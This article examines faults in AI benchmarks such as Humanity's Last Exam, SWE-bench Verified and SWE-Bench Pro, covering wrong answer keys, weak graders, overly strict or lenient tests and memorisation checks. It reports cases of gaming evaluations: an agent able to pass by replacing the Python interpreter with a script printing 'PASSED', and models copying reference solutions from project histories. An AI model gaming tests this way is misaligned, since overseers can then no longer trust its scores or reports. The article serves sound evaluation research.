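*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's collection of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that all scores rose after the fixes while rankings stayed broadly similar. This would be expected if the faults were spread evenly. A faulty problem that no model can pass denies every model a chance to score, so it narrows the gaps between scores without changing their order. A few repaired problems can still matter when models have close scores. For example, Fable 5's 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 amounts to about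 five problems.

### Why hard benchmarks attract errors

The way developers select hard questions tends to increase the share of faulty ones. HLE's developers tested each submitted question on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. This removes easy questions, but a question with a wrong answer key passes almost automatically, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

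Let e be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, and p the share of sound questions that the models answer correctly. If every question with a wrong key passes, the share of wrong keys among the questions that remain is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − p))

Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answer keys, and the benchmark keeps only questions where the models' answers don't match the key. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain along with all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21% (50/240). If the models solve 95% of the sound questions, it rises to 51%. The benchmark's error rate therefore increases as the models used for filtering improve, even if contributors make the same number of mistakes.

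The effect could be large in HLE. Phan and colleagues recorded over 70,000 attempts to submit a question. The models failed about 13,000 of these, which then went to human review. If 5% of all attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed the filter, reviewers would have received about 3,500 questions with wrong keys, or 27% of the questions they reviewed. The 5% is an assumption, and some attempts may have been revisions of the same question, but an error rate this high could arise without unusual carelessness.

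Human review should have reduced the number of wrong answers. HLE had two rounds of review, but the instructions for the first did not require reviewers to verify an answer's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. Many questions at this level can't be checked in that time. Reviewers could judge whether a question was clear, difficult and in the right field, but they would often have missed a wrong answer that was explained confidently.

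The prizes for contributors probably added to the problem. To win a share of the $500,000, a contributor had to write a question that models got wrong, and one way to do that is to rely on an obscure exception or an unusual reading. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI agents for scientific research, argued that HLE's rules had encouraged such "gotcha" questions, which confused the people who wrote and reviewed them.

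HLE's developers also paid people to report errors after its release. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), this programme ended on 21 March 2025, and the developers removed every correctly reported error. They also removed questions that models could easily answer with a web search, and replaced some of the deleted ones from a reserve pool. They released the final version of 2,500 questions on 3 April, and models scored about the same as before. The clean-up relied on people choosing to check questions and report errors, and it evidently missed most of the errors that FutureHouse reported that summer.

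A developer can avoid much of this by having a second expert solve each question before models filter it. This costs more because the expert also solves questions that turn out to be too easy. The developer can spend less by having experts solve only the questions that pass the filter, as long as it plans to discard perhaps a quarter of them.

### Three estimates for Humanity's Last Exam

Published error estimates for HLE range from about 18% to figures that seem to imply errors in most of the exam. FutureHouse examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025 and reported that peer-reviewed literature contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers or their explanations. Phan and colleagues then had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and put the rate at about 18%. *HLE-Verified* (2026), from Alibaba, the Chinese developer of the Qwen models, covered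 the whole exam. It accepted 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

| Estimate | Questions covered | What counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology, without images | Published evidence conflicts with the answer or its explanation | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues, main rule | A subset in biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the answer after more than one review | 18% |
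| Phan and colleagues, one objection | The same subset | A single expert disagrees | 25% |
| HLE-Verified | All 2,500 | A fault in the question, answer or explanation | 46% revised, 28% uncertain |

Most of the gap between 29% and 18% seems to come from the rule for settling disagreements between reviewers. When Phan and colleagues counted a question as faulty if even one expert objected to it, which they considered close to FutureHouse's method, their rate rose from 18% to 25%. That accounts for seven of the eleven points. The other four could come from differences in the questions or reviewers, or from chance.

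Phan and colleagues describe their figure as a rate of expert disagreement, and point out that physicians often disagree about complex health questions. This is a fair defence of the question writers, but it defends the exam less well because HLE accepts only one answer to each question. If competent experts can't agree on that answer, a model that gives the other one loses a point for reasons that have little to do with its ability.

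FutureHouse's figure also depends on how it classified ambiguous answers. It checked the answers with Crow, its own literature-search agent, and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%, and that the other 20% were "nuanced" cases where the outcome depended on interpretation. Counting these as faulty would raise the rate to about half.

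Judging whether a benchmark answer is wrong can depend on a fine distinction, as in one of FutureHouse's examples. An HLE question asks how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampule (a sealed glass container) after opening it in a sterile environment, and the benchmark's answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the US pharmacy standard as allowing one hour for vials but requiring immediate use for ampules. A slide from a public meeting seems to support the one-hour answer, and FutureHouse suspects that it misled both the question writer and AI research tools. A model could therefore score a point by finding the same misleading slide.

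The margin of 3.7 points understates the uncertainty. A simple random sample of 321 questions with a rate of 29% would normally have a 95% margin of about five points, and neither margin accounts for possible mistakes by the reviewers. FutureHouse also builds tools for reading scientific literature, so finding benchmark answers that the literature contradicts is good publicity for it, which is a reason to check the examples it published. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

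The 29% is a share of 321 questions, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to all of HLE. It amounts to 93 questions, which is less than 4% of the exam. The true share for the whole exam is probably much higher than 4%, because every subject went through the same selection process. But neither FutureHouse nor Phan and colleagues measured it in mathematics, which supplies 41% of the questions.

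HLE-Verified covers mathematics. Its reviewers accepted only 27% of the exam's items unchanged, but the share with correct answers may be higher. They also checked the explanation that accompanies each answer, so the 1,143 revised items include any with a correct answer but a wrong explanation. Wrong explanations don't affect scores, because the grader compares only final answers. The reviewers marked another 689 items "uncertain" because they couldn't determine whether the items were correct, so many of those may be sound.

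The change in scores is a better guide to how many faults matter. Seven leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or the answer had been wrong. If those items produced the whole gain, they made up between 18% (7/40) and 33% (10/30) of the exam. This crude estimate agrees well with the other two and suggests that roughly a fifth to a third of HLE's items had faults that affected scores.

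Alibaba has an interest in the result because its own models are tested on this exam. A more specific concern is that HLE-Verified used models to help check answers. An unsure expert may well accept an answer that several models agree on, and the revised key will then favour models that give similar answers. This bias would also raise scores, so the higher scores can't rule it out. A convincing check would have outside experts solve a random sample of the revised questions without seeing either the original or the revised key.

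The original developers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since produced their own replacement, HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis, they built it by cleaning and refining the original questions with help from research communities. Half of its 1,000 questions test reasoning and half test knowledge.

A model's score on HLE-Diamond can't be compared directly with its old HLE score. Artificial Analysis used to run only the 2,158 questions without images, whereas HLE-Diamond includes 272 with images. The developers also kept only 1,000 of the questions, which changes the mix of subjects and difficulty as well as the error rate. If a model gains 15 points between the two versions, the gain could come from more accurate answer keys, easier questions or both. Separating these causes would require comparing scores on the same questions before and after correction.

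HLE-Diamond also creates a new problem for models that can't accept images. They receive only the text of the 272 image questions, but Artificial Analysis grades them on all 1,000 questions, so up to 27% of the exam may lack information they need. This grading is reasonable if the score is supposed to reward the ability to read images, but misleading if someone uses the score to compare how well two models reason.

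### Looking for faults in the pattern of scores

Faulty questions can also leave signs in the scores that auditors can look for without knowing the subject. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for questions that strong models fail and weak models pass. It uses item response theory, the technique behind fitted scales such as the ECI, to give each question its own difficulty and slope. The slope should be positive, because more capable models should be more likely to answer correctly, so a negative slope suggests a problem with the question.

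An invented example shows why a wrong answer key has this effect. A question has four options, and its key marks a wrong one as correct. Models that don't know the answer guess at random.

| Models | Share who know the answer | Score with the right key | Score with the wrong key | Score with a wrong key and no options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Middling | 50% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
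| Strong | 95% | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Scores on a question rise with model ability if its answer key is correct, but fall from 25% to 1% if the key is wrong, because strong models no longer guess and so hardly ever choose the incorrect option listed in the key.

The last column shows a serious limitation. If models have to write their own answer, weak ones almost never arrive at the particular wrong answer in the key, so every model scores zero, just as on a sound question that is too hard for all of them. Statistical detection therefore works much better on multiple-choice exams such as MMLU than on FrontierMath, where each answer is a number or expression that the model has to compute. An exception is a key that contains a common mistake, since weak models may make the same mistake and be marked correct.

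Truong and colleagues (2025) tested a related method in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that a model's average score summarizes its ability well, calculated the expected range of several statistics for each question, and flagged questions that fell outside it. One simple such statistic is the correlation between getting a question right and scoring well on the rest. On nine widely used benchmarks, experts confirmed that up to 84% of the flagged questions had problems. Truong and colleagues further reduced the experts' work by having a language model review the questions first.

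The 84% is the best result, not the average, and it doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed. The share of correct flags also depends on how many faulty questions a benchmark has, even if the method works equally well. Suppose a method catches 60% of faulty questions and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. In a 1,000-question benchmark with 50 faulty questions, it flags 30 of them and 19 sound ones, so 61% of the flags are correct. With only ten faulty questions, it flags six of them and about 20 sound ones, so 23% are correct.

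Chance is one of several causes of false alarms, particularly if few models have been tested. If five strong models each have a 60% chance of answering a sound question correctly and five weak ones each have a 40% chance, the weak group will get more right answers than the strong group about 17% of the time. A benchmark of 1,000 such questions would produce about 170 false alarms, so the method needs results from dozens of models.

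A question can also test a different ability from the rest of the benchmark. A benchmark that is mostly mathematics might include a few questions about poetry, and the models that are best at mathematics might do poorly on them. A method that assumes every question tests the same ability would flag the poetry questions as faulty. If the developer deleted them without asking an expert, the benchmark would tilt further towards mathematics, and its scores would look more consistent.

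Strong models can fail sound questions for other reasons. They may refuse a harmless biology question because it resembles a dangerous one, or run out of tokens (the units of text that models produce) before finishing. These failures come from the models or the test conditions, so correcting the answer key wouldn't help. An expert has to read the models' written answers to tell which explanation is right.

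Contamination can hide a wrong answer key. If a benchmark's questions and answer keys are in a model's training data, the model may repeat a wrong key from memory. If strong models are more likely to have memorised it, they do better than weak ones on the faulty question, and its slope looks normal. The random sample that experts solve therefore needs to include questions with no statistical sign of error.

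### When the grader is wrong

Even with corrected questions and answer keys, a benchmark can give wrong scores if the grader doesn't recognise a right answer. Equal mathematical expressions can look very different, and many benchmarks now use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the key. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (2026) measured the errors this kind of grading can cause on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

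The researchers first cleaned the collection by hand. They checked that each problem was solvable and had an answer a grader could verify, and restored missing diagrams and other information. The result, Omni-MATH-2, has 4,181 problems with exact answers. They labelled another 247 problems, about 6% of the total, as unsuitable for ordinary grading, for example because they ask for a proof or an estimate.

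They then graded the same answers with two judges: Omni-Judge, which came with the original benchmark, and GPT-5 mini, a newer model from OpenAI. Where the two disagreed, experts found that Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. That figure covers only the disagreements, so Omni-Judge's overall error rate could be much lower. If the judges disagreed on one answer in ten, for example, Omni-Judge would be wrong on about 9.6% of all answers, plus any on which both judges made the same mistake.

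An error rate of that size can be larger than the difference between two leading models. It also tends to be higher on hard problems, where answers are more complicated and a weak judge has more trouble comparing them. Judge errors can then keep scores from rising while models are still improving, which makes the benchmark appear saturated. On the 247 unsuitable problems, neither judge identified what was wrong. Both compared the answer with the key, as instructed, even where the comparison made no sense.

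Auditing grades by comparing two judges takes little expert time, because experts need to examine only the answers on which the judges disagree, plus a small random sample of the rest. Such an audit would be useful for the Artificial Analysis index, because a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna at its medium setting, grades the answers in HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience and GDP.pdf, which together make up 30% of the index. A systematic error by that grader, such as accepting answers more readily when they are worded like its own, would affect all three benchmarks, however carefully their developers had checked the questions.

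## Finding broken tests in coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench grade code with automatic tests rather than an answer key, because there are usually many correct ways to repair a program. A broken test can reject correct code or accept code that only partly fixes the problem, and an audit that finds one of these faults can easily miss the other.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

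Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue that the developers of an open-source Python project have already fixed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the model never sees:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. They check that the patch solves the problem.
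- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

A patch has to pass every test in both groups. One that passes 49 of 50 tests scores the same as no patch, so a single bad test can make a task unfair.

Developers write the fail-to-pass tests in the same change as their fix, to confirm that their own fix works, so the tests can require details that aren't in the issue. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue is about a setting called `copy` that the library ignores. A reasonable programmer might make the setting work, but the developers decided to retire it. The test requires a warning with the exact wording they agreed on in a later discussion that the model can't see.

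### The 2024 screening and Epoch AI's estimate

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems for unclear issues and for tests likely to reject valid solutions. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on both criteria, and a 2 or 3 from any one of them was enough to exclude it. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the problems for unfair tests and 38.3% for unclear issues, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. That left about 540 problems, of which 500 became SWE-bench Verified.

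The rule was strict, but it mostly covered one kind of fault. Reviewers had no rating for tests that accept wrong code and could report them only in a free-text box for other major problems. They also weren't necessarily experts in the projects, although they had time to study the code.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, judged the remaining error rate to be relatively low, between 5% and 10%. They found 85 problems that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) faulty. If 35% of all 85 are faulty, those faulty problems make up about 6% of the benchmark. The estimate rose to 10% when they also applied the 35% rate to problems that only one or two of the five submissions had solved. This calculation assumes that problems solved by three or more submissions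 have no faults.

### OpenAI's audit of the problems o3 failed

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a much larger review. OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

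| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Number of problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any of these | 59.4% | 82 |

One task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, has a test that is too strict. Pylint can draw diagrams of a program's classes, and the issue describes a bug where these diagrams ignore type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. The issue never mentions the name, and a patch can draw the diagrams correctly without such a function. But if the function is missing, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file. A model can pass only by guessing the name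 or reproducing it from its training data.

In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover more than the issue does. The issue is that a function for solving equations of the form xⁿ = a in arithmetic with remainders misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of the divisor. The developers' change fixed this and two other issues with the same function, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the fault described in the prompt but failed because they hadn't fixed the other two.

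The 82 faulty problems are 59.4% of the 138 problems, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that figure as a share of the whole benchmark. They are 16.4% of all 500 problems if the other 362 are sound.

Even this minimum is well above Epoch AI's range of 5–10%. The gap exists because OpenAI's review found faults in a larger share of the problems it examined. At Brand and Denain's rate of 35%, OpenAI's 138 problems would include only 48 faulty ones, or 9.7% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain say they deliberately counted doubtful cases as faulty, so a more forgiving standard is unlikely to explain their lower rate. A better explanation is that OpenAI had six or more engineers review each problem, since each extra reviewer is another chance to notice a fault. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still cites the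 5–10% estimate.

### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Its developers had tried to prevent unfair tests. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts added a list of requirements to each problem and, where necessary, described the interface the code should have. People also checked whether the tests were relevant and gave consistent results.

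A day after the recommendation, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. The audit found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply one. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests require a wrong answer. The value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so an "is not one of" operator should return true, but the test requires false. Flipt's developers had made this mistake in their own code and fixed it after the version that the benchmark copied. One person's AI-assisted review isn't a reliable estimate of an error rate, but anyone can check these examples.

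OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter analysed each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision; 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation, five months after making it.

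Some faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specify one space and the hidden test requires two. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

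Scale AI has since reviewed all 731 tasks with Reflection AI, another AI company. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report repairing 391 tasks and removing 89. The total of 480, or 66%, overstates how many tasks had unfair or incomplete tests, because for 223 of the repaired tasks they changed only the files that run the grading.

| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
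| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Grading software or test environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The first three rows correspond roughly to OpenAI's categories. They add up to 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark, close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent-assisted review.

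The repairs also show that models had been failing some tasks because of the instructions. One task asks for a scan of installed Mac applications. The hidden test expects the name "Sample", but nothing told the model to remove ".app" from "Sample.app". No model configuration had solved the original task. After Dan and colleagues added a sentence about the ending, without changing the test, all five systems they tried solved it.

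### What an audit of failures misses

In these audits, OpenAI's engineers reviewed only the 138 Verified problems that o3 often failed and the 286 Pro tasks that the filter flagged. They did not review the other 362 Verified problems or the other 445 Pro tasks, so the counts of faulty tasks are lower bounds.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for overly strict tests in every task, including those that models usually passed. They gave each task's instructions and tests to two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as too strict only if both models answered no. They checked the method on 206 tasks already sorted as too strict or sound based on human reviews and model results. It flagged 89% of the too-strict tasks and 4% of the sound ones.

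Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. The Verified figure is higher than OpenAI's minimum of 16.4%, partly because they use a broader criterion. They count a task if at least one reasonable fix would fail its tests, even if most models write a fix that passes.

The results suggest looking for overly strict tests among the problems that models fail. The method flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the top 30 public submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the submissions solved. Since it flags about 4% of sound tasks, many of the flags in the easier group could be false alarms.

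Because a model's flag can be wrong, Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks and rerun 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% now passed. But loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. When they made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and a closer look suggested that many of these missed a case the original test was right to check. In one flagged pylint task, the loosened test would accept any folder path containing "pylint". The 61% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the share of patches that were correct.

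### Tests that accept incomplete work

A test that checks too little makes a task easier to pass, so the task is unlikely to appear in a list of failures. To find these tests, auditors have to examine patches that passed. One wrong patch that passes proves the test is weak. Someone has to decide whether a failed patch was correct before it can prove anything about the test.

SWE-bench's tests are weak partly because it runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix, so it can pass a patch that breaks something the other test files would have caught. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of the developers' tests on patches from three coding tools. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified then failed. They also generated new tests to find patches that behaved differently from the developers'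 fix, and inspected a sample by hand. They estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which had raised the tools' scores by about six points.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for weak tests by having GPT-5 write new ones for the parts of the code that each fix affects. GPT-5 then wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to reject those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions, or about 20%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. An earlier tool, *UTBoost* (2025), had rejected only 105 of the same patches, about 1%, so the number of weak tests found depends heavily on how thorough the search is.

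New tests can also be unfair if they require details specific to the developers' fix. Yu and colleagues found this problem in their own tests for 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected those tests by hand. Even with those 53 tasks excluded, the stronger tests rejected 1,683 (15%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests.

An example from Yu and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell a thorough test from an overly strict one. A Django issue is a request for the web framework to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only text passwords, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, but they fail a new test with a numerical password. The missing conversion is a real weakness, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numerical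 passwords, so an auditor looking for overly strict tests could object to the new one.

Grading software can also pass a model that hasn't solved the task. SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its tests on the same virtual machine the model had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could pass without changing any of the project's code, by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED". The new version copies the patch to a clean machine before grading it.

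Overly strict and overly lenient tests distort scores in opposite directions. Counting every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would add a median of 45 solved tasks to a top-30 submission on SWE-bench Verified, while Yu and colleagues' stronger tests removed about 73 on average. Together, the two corrections would lower a typical score by five or six points, even though OpenAI's audit seemed to show that the benchmark understated models' abilities. This estimate is rough, because the two studies may not have used the same 30 submissions and both corrections probably go too far. It also covers only whether a patch works, and METR's maintainers rejected some working patches for their quality.

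### The auditor's interest

OpenAI develops models that these benchmarks rank, so it benefits if people stop using a benchmark on which its rivals do well. In Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, for example, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark in June 2026, before OpenAI's audit, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to The Decoder, the change raised Codex's index score from 65 to 76 and put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

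Auditors with different interests found similar problems, so OpenAI is unlikely to have invented or greatly exaggerated them. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts it reviewed. Datacurve has an interest in this result because it makes DeepSWE, the benchmark that Artificial Analysis chose as the replacement. Scale AI has an interest in defending its own benchmark, but its repairs point to a similar number of faulty tasks as OpenAI's audit. Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University also found many overly strict tests in both benchmarks.

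However, outsiders can't check OpenAI's individual decisions because OpenAI published its finding about SWE-Bench Pro but not the label for each task, as Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. He argues that every leaderboard should come with a record of what reviewers found and removed, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

Using o3 to select the Verified problems for review could also unintentionally introduce a bias. If o3 reliably solves a faulty problem that Claude fails, the reviewers never see it. Deleting the 82 faulty problems would then remove failures from o3's record but leave some of Claude's unfair failures in place. Selecting problems that models from several developers fail would reduce this bias.

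## Turning an error rate into a ceiling

A benchmark's error ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could be expected to get, given the faulty items. It equals 100% minus the error rate only if models never pass a faulty item. In practice they pass many, so the common calculation, in which 10% faulty items give a ceiling of 90%, puts the ceiling too low.

Let e be the share of items that are faulty, p a model's success rate on the sound items, and g its success rate on the faulty ones. Then

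score = (1 − e)p + e·g

A perfect model solves every sound item, so p is 1 and

ceiling = 1 − e + e·g

The value of g depends on the kind of fault. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are faulty. Forty have a wrong answer key, so a perfect model fails them all. Another 40 have two equally natural readings, so the model passes about half of them. The last 20 have tests that are too lenient, so it passes them all. In total, it passes about 40 of the 100 faulty items, so g is 0.4 and the ceiling is 94%.

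Because p can't be more than 1, the first equation also gives a minimum for g:

g ≥ (score − (1 − e)) / e

When a score is above 1 − e, this minimum is the number of faulty items the model must have passed even if it passed every sound one. Below 1 − e, the minimum is negative and therefore uninformative.

### Scores above the simple ceiling

OpenAI's audit found 82 flawed problems among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, which puts the ceiling at 83.6% if models can't pass any of them. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies the release) gives a score of 93.9%, averaged over five runs, or 469.5 problems per run. Only 418 problems are outside the flawed group, so the model must have passed at least 51.5 of the 82 on average, or 63%. The blog post *How good is Mythos?* makes the same argument. A table from R&D World (2026) gives Claude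 Mythos 5 a score of 95.5%, which had raised the minimum to 73% by June.

The true figures are probably higher, because these minimums assume that the models solved every sound problem. If Mythos Preview solved 97% of the sound problems, it passed 78% of the flawed ones. A higher error rate also raises the minimum. If 23% of the problems have overly strict tests, as Aggarwal and Hu estimate, Mythos Preview must have passed at least 73% of those.

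SWE-Bench Pro shows the same pattern. OpenAI judged about 30% of its tasks broken, which suggests a ceiling of 70%, but the top score at the time of the audit was 80.3%. To reach that score, the model must have passed at least 34% of the broken tasks. That 34% depends on which of OpenAI's two reviews one uses and on how one treats tasks whose main fault is a lenient test, since any competent model can pass those.

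| Review | Tasks judged broken | Minimum share of them passed | Tasks with mainly lenient tests | Minimum share of the other broken tasks passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-assisted | 27.4% | 28% | 4.1% | 15% |
| Five engineers | 34.1% | 42% | 9.4% | 20% |

The last column assumes the model passed every task with lenient tests. On that assumption, the top score on SWE-Bench Pro is much less surprising than the top score on Verified, where nearly all the flaws OpenAI counted make a task harder to pass.

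### How models pass tasks they should fail

Most of OpenAI's 82 labels are probably right, but "flawed" doesn't mean "impossible". OpenAI itself describes the problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a test that rejects many correct patches can still accept others. The auditors may have called some hard tasks impossible, but a score of 93.9% leaves only 30.5 failures. If models could never pass a truly flawed problem, at least 51 of the labels would have to be wrong, and OpenAI's repeated reviews make that many mistakes unlikely.

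Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 Verified problems because they don't run reliably on its machines. Models had already solved 11 of the 16 at least once in another group's runs, so at most five appear impossible to pass. Those five would lower the ceiling by one point, compared with 3.2 points if all 16 were impossible.

Skill can explain some of the passes. In 26 of the 82 flawed problems, the tests check features that the issue doesn't mention, and a thorough programmer might notice and fix those too. Another seven problems have miscellaneous flaws. Even if Mythos Preview passed all 33 of these, it still had to pass at least 18.5, or 38%, of the 49 problems whose tests require one particular implementation. A model that knows a project's conventions could guess some of the required names, such as the obvious `get_annotation` for a function that gets an annotation. Following conventions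 is a useful ability, but a fix that uses the required name isn't necessarily better than one that uses another.

Contamination is the other main explanation, and OpenAI has direct evidence of it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. This information came from its training, since the task didn't include it.

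OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every problem in the benchmark, trying different prompts over 15 turns, to see what they could reproduce. Each model reproduced the developers' fix, or exact details of the task, for at least some problems. Given only a Django task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word.

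These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model could reproduce. GPT-5 could also see the fix while it asked the questions, so it could have revealed part of the answer, although a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. And a model that can recite a fix when pressed may still solve the problem during the test by working it out.

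In SWE-Bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix. According to Scale Labs, the developers chose public projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code, because AI companies would be less likely to train on them. But VentureBeat reports that the test environments contained each project's full version history, including the change with the reference solution, so a model could look up the answer without having memorised it. Epoch AI prevents this in its own runs of Verified by deleting the later history and blocking internet access. Running the same model with and without the history would show how much of its score comes from looking up the answer.

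### Anthropic's check for memorised solutions

Anthropic tested whether memorisation could explain Mythos Preview's results. A Claude model compared every patch with the developers' fix and estimated the probability that the patch came from memory. It looked for signs such as identical comments, or identical code where other approaches would have worked, and was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program looked for copied comments. If any model's attempt at a problem looked suspicious, Anthropic removed that problem for all the models and recalculated the scores.

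At a threshold of 0.7, this removed between 8% and 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead was 13.1 points before the problems were removed. Mythos Preview also stayed well ahead at other thresholds, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

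In a blog post summarised in *How good is Mythos?*, K. Matthew Dupree objects that this conclusion depends on how well the detector works. In his simulation, a new model's gains come entirely from memory, yet the method can consistently report that they are real if the detector is sometimes wrong.

In an invented example with 100 problems, an older model solves 80. A newer one solves the same 80 and has memorised the answers to 12 more, but is otherwise no better. The detector catches three of the 12 memorised solutions and wrongly flags eight problems that both models solved without memorisation. Removing the 11 flagged problems leaves 89, of which the older model solved 72 (81%) and the newer one 81 (91%). The newer model's lead falls only from 12 points to 10, even though all of it came from memorisation. Changing the detector's threshold doesn't help if the memorised solutions look as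 original as the others.

The example also reproduces Anthropic's finding that, as the suspicious problems were put back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that this fits a model that had memorised some of the harder problems.

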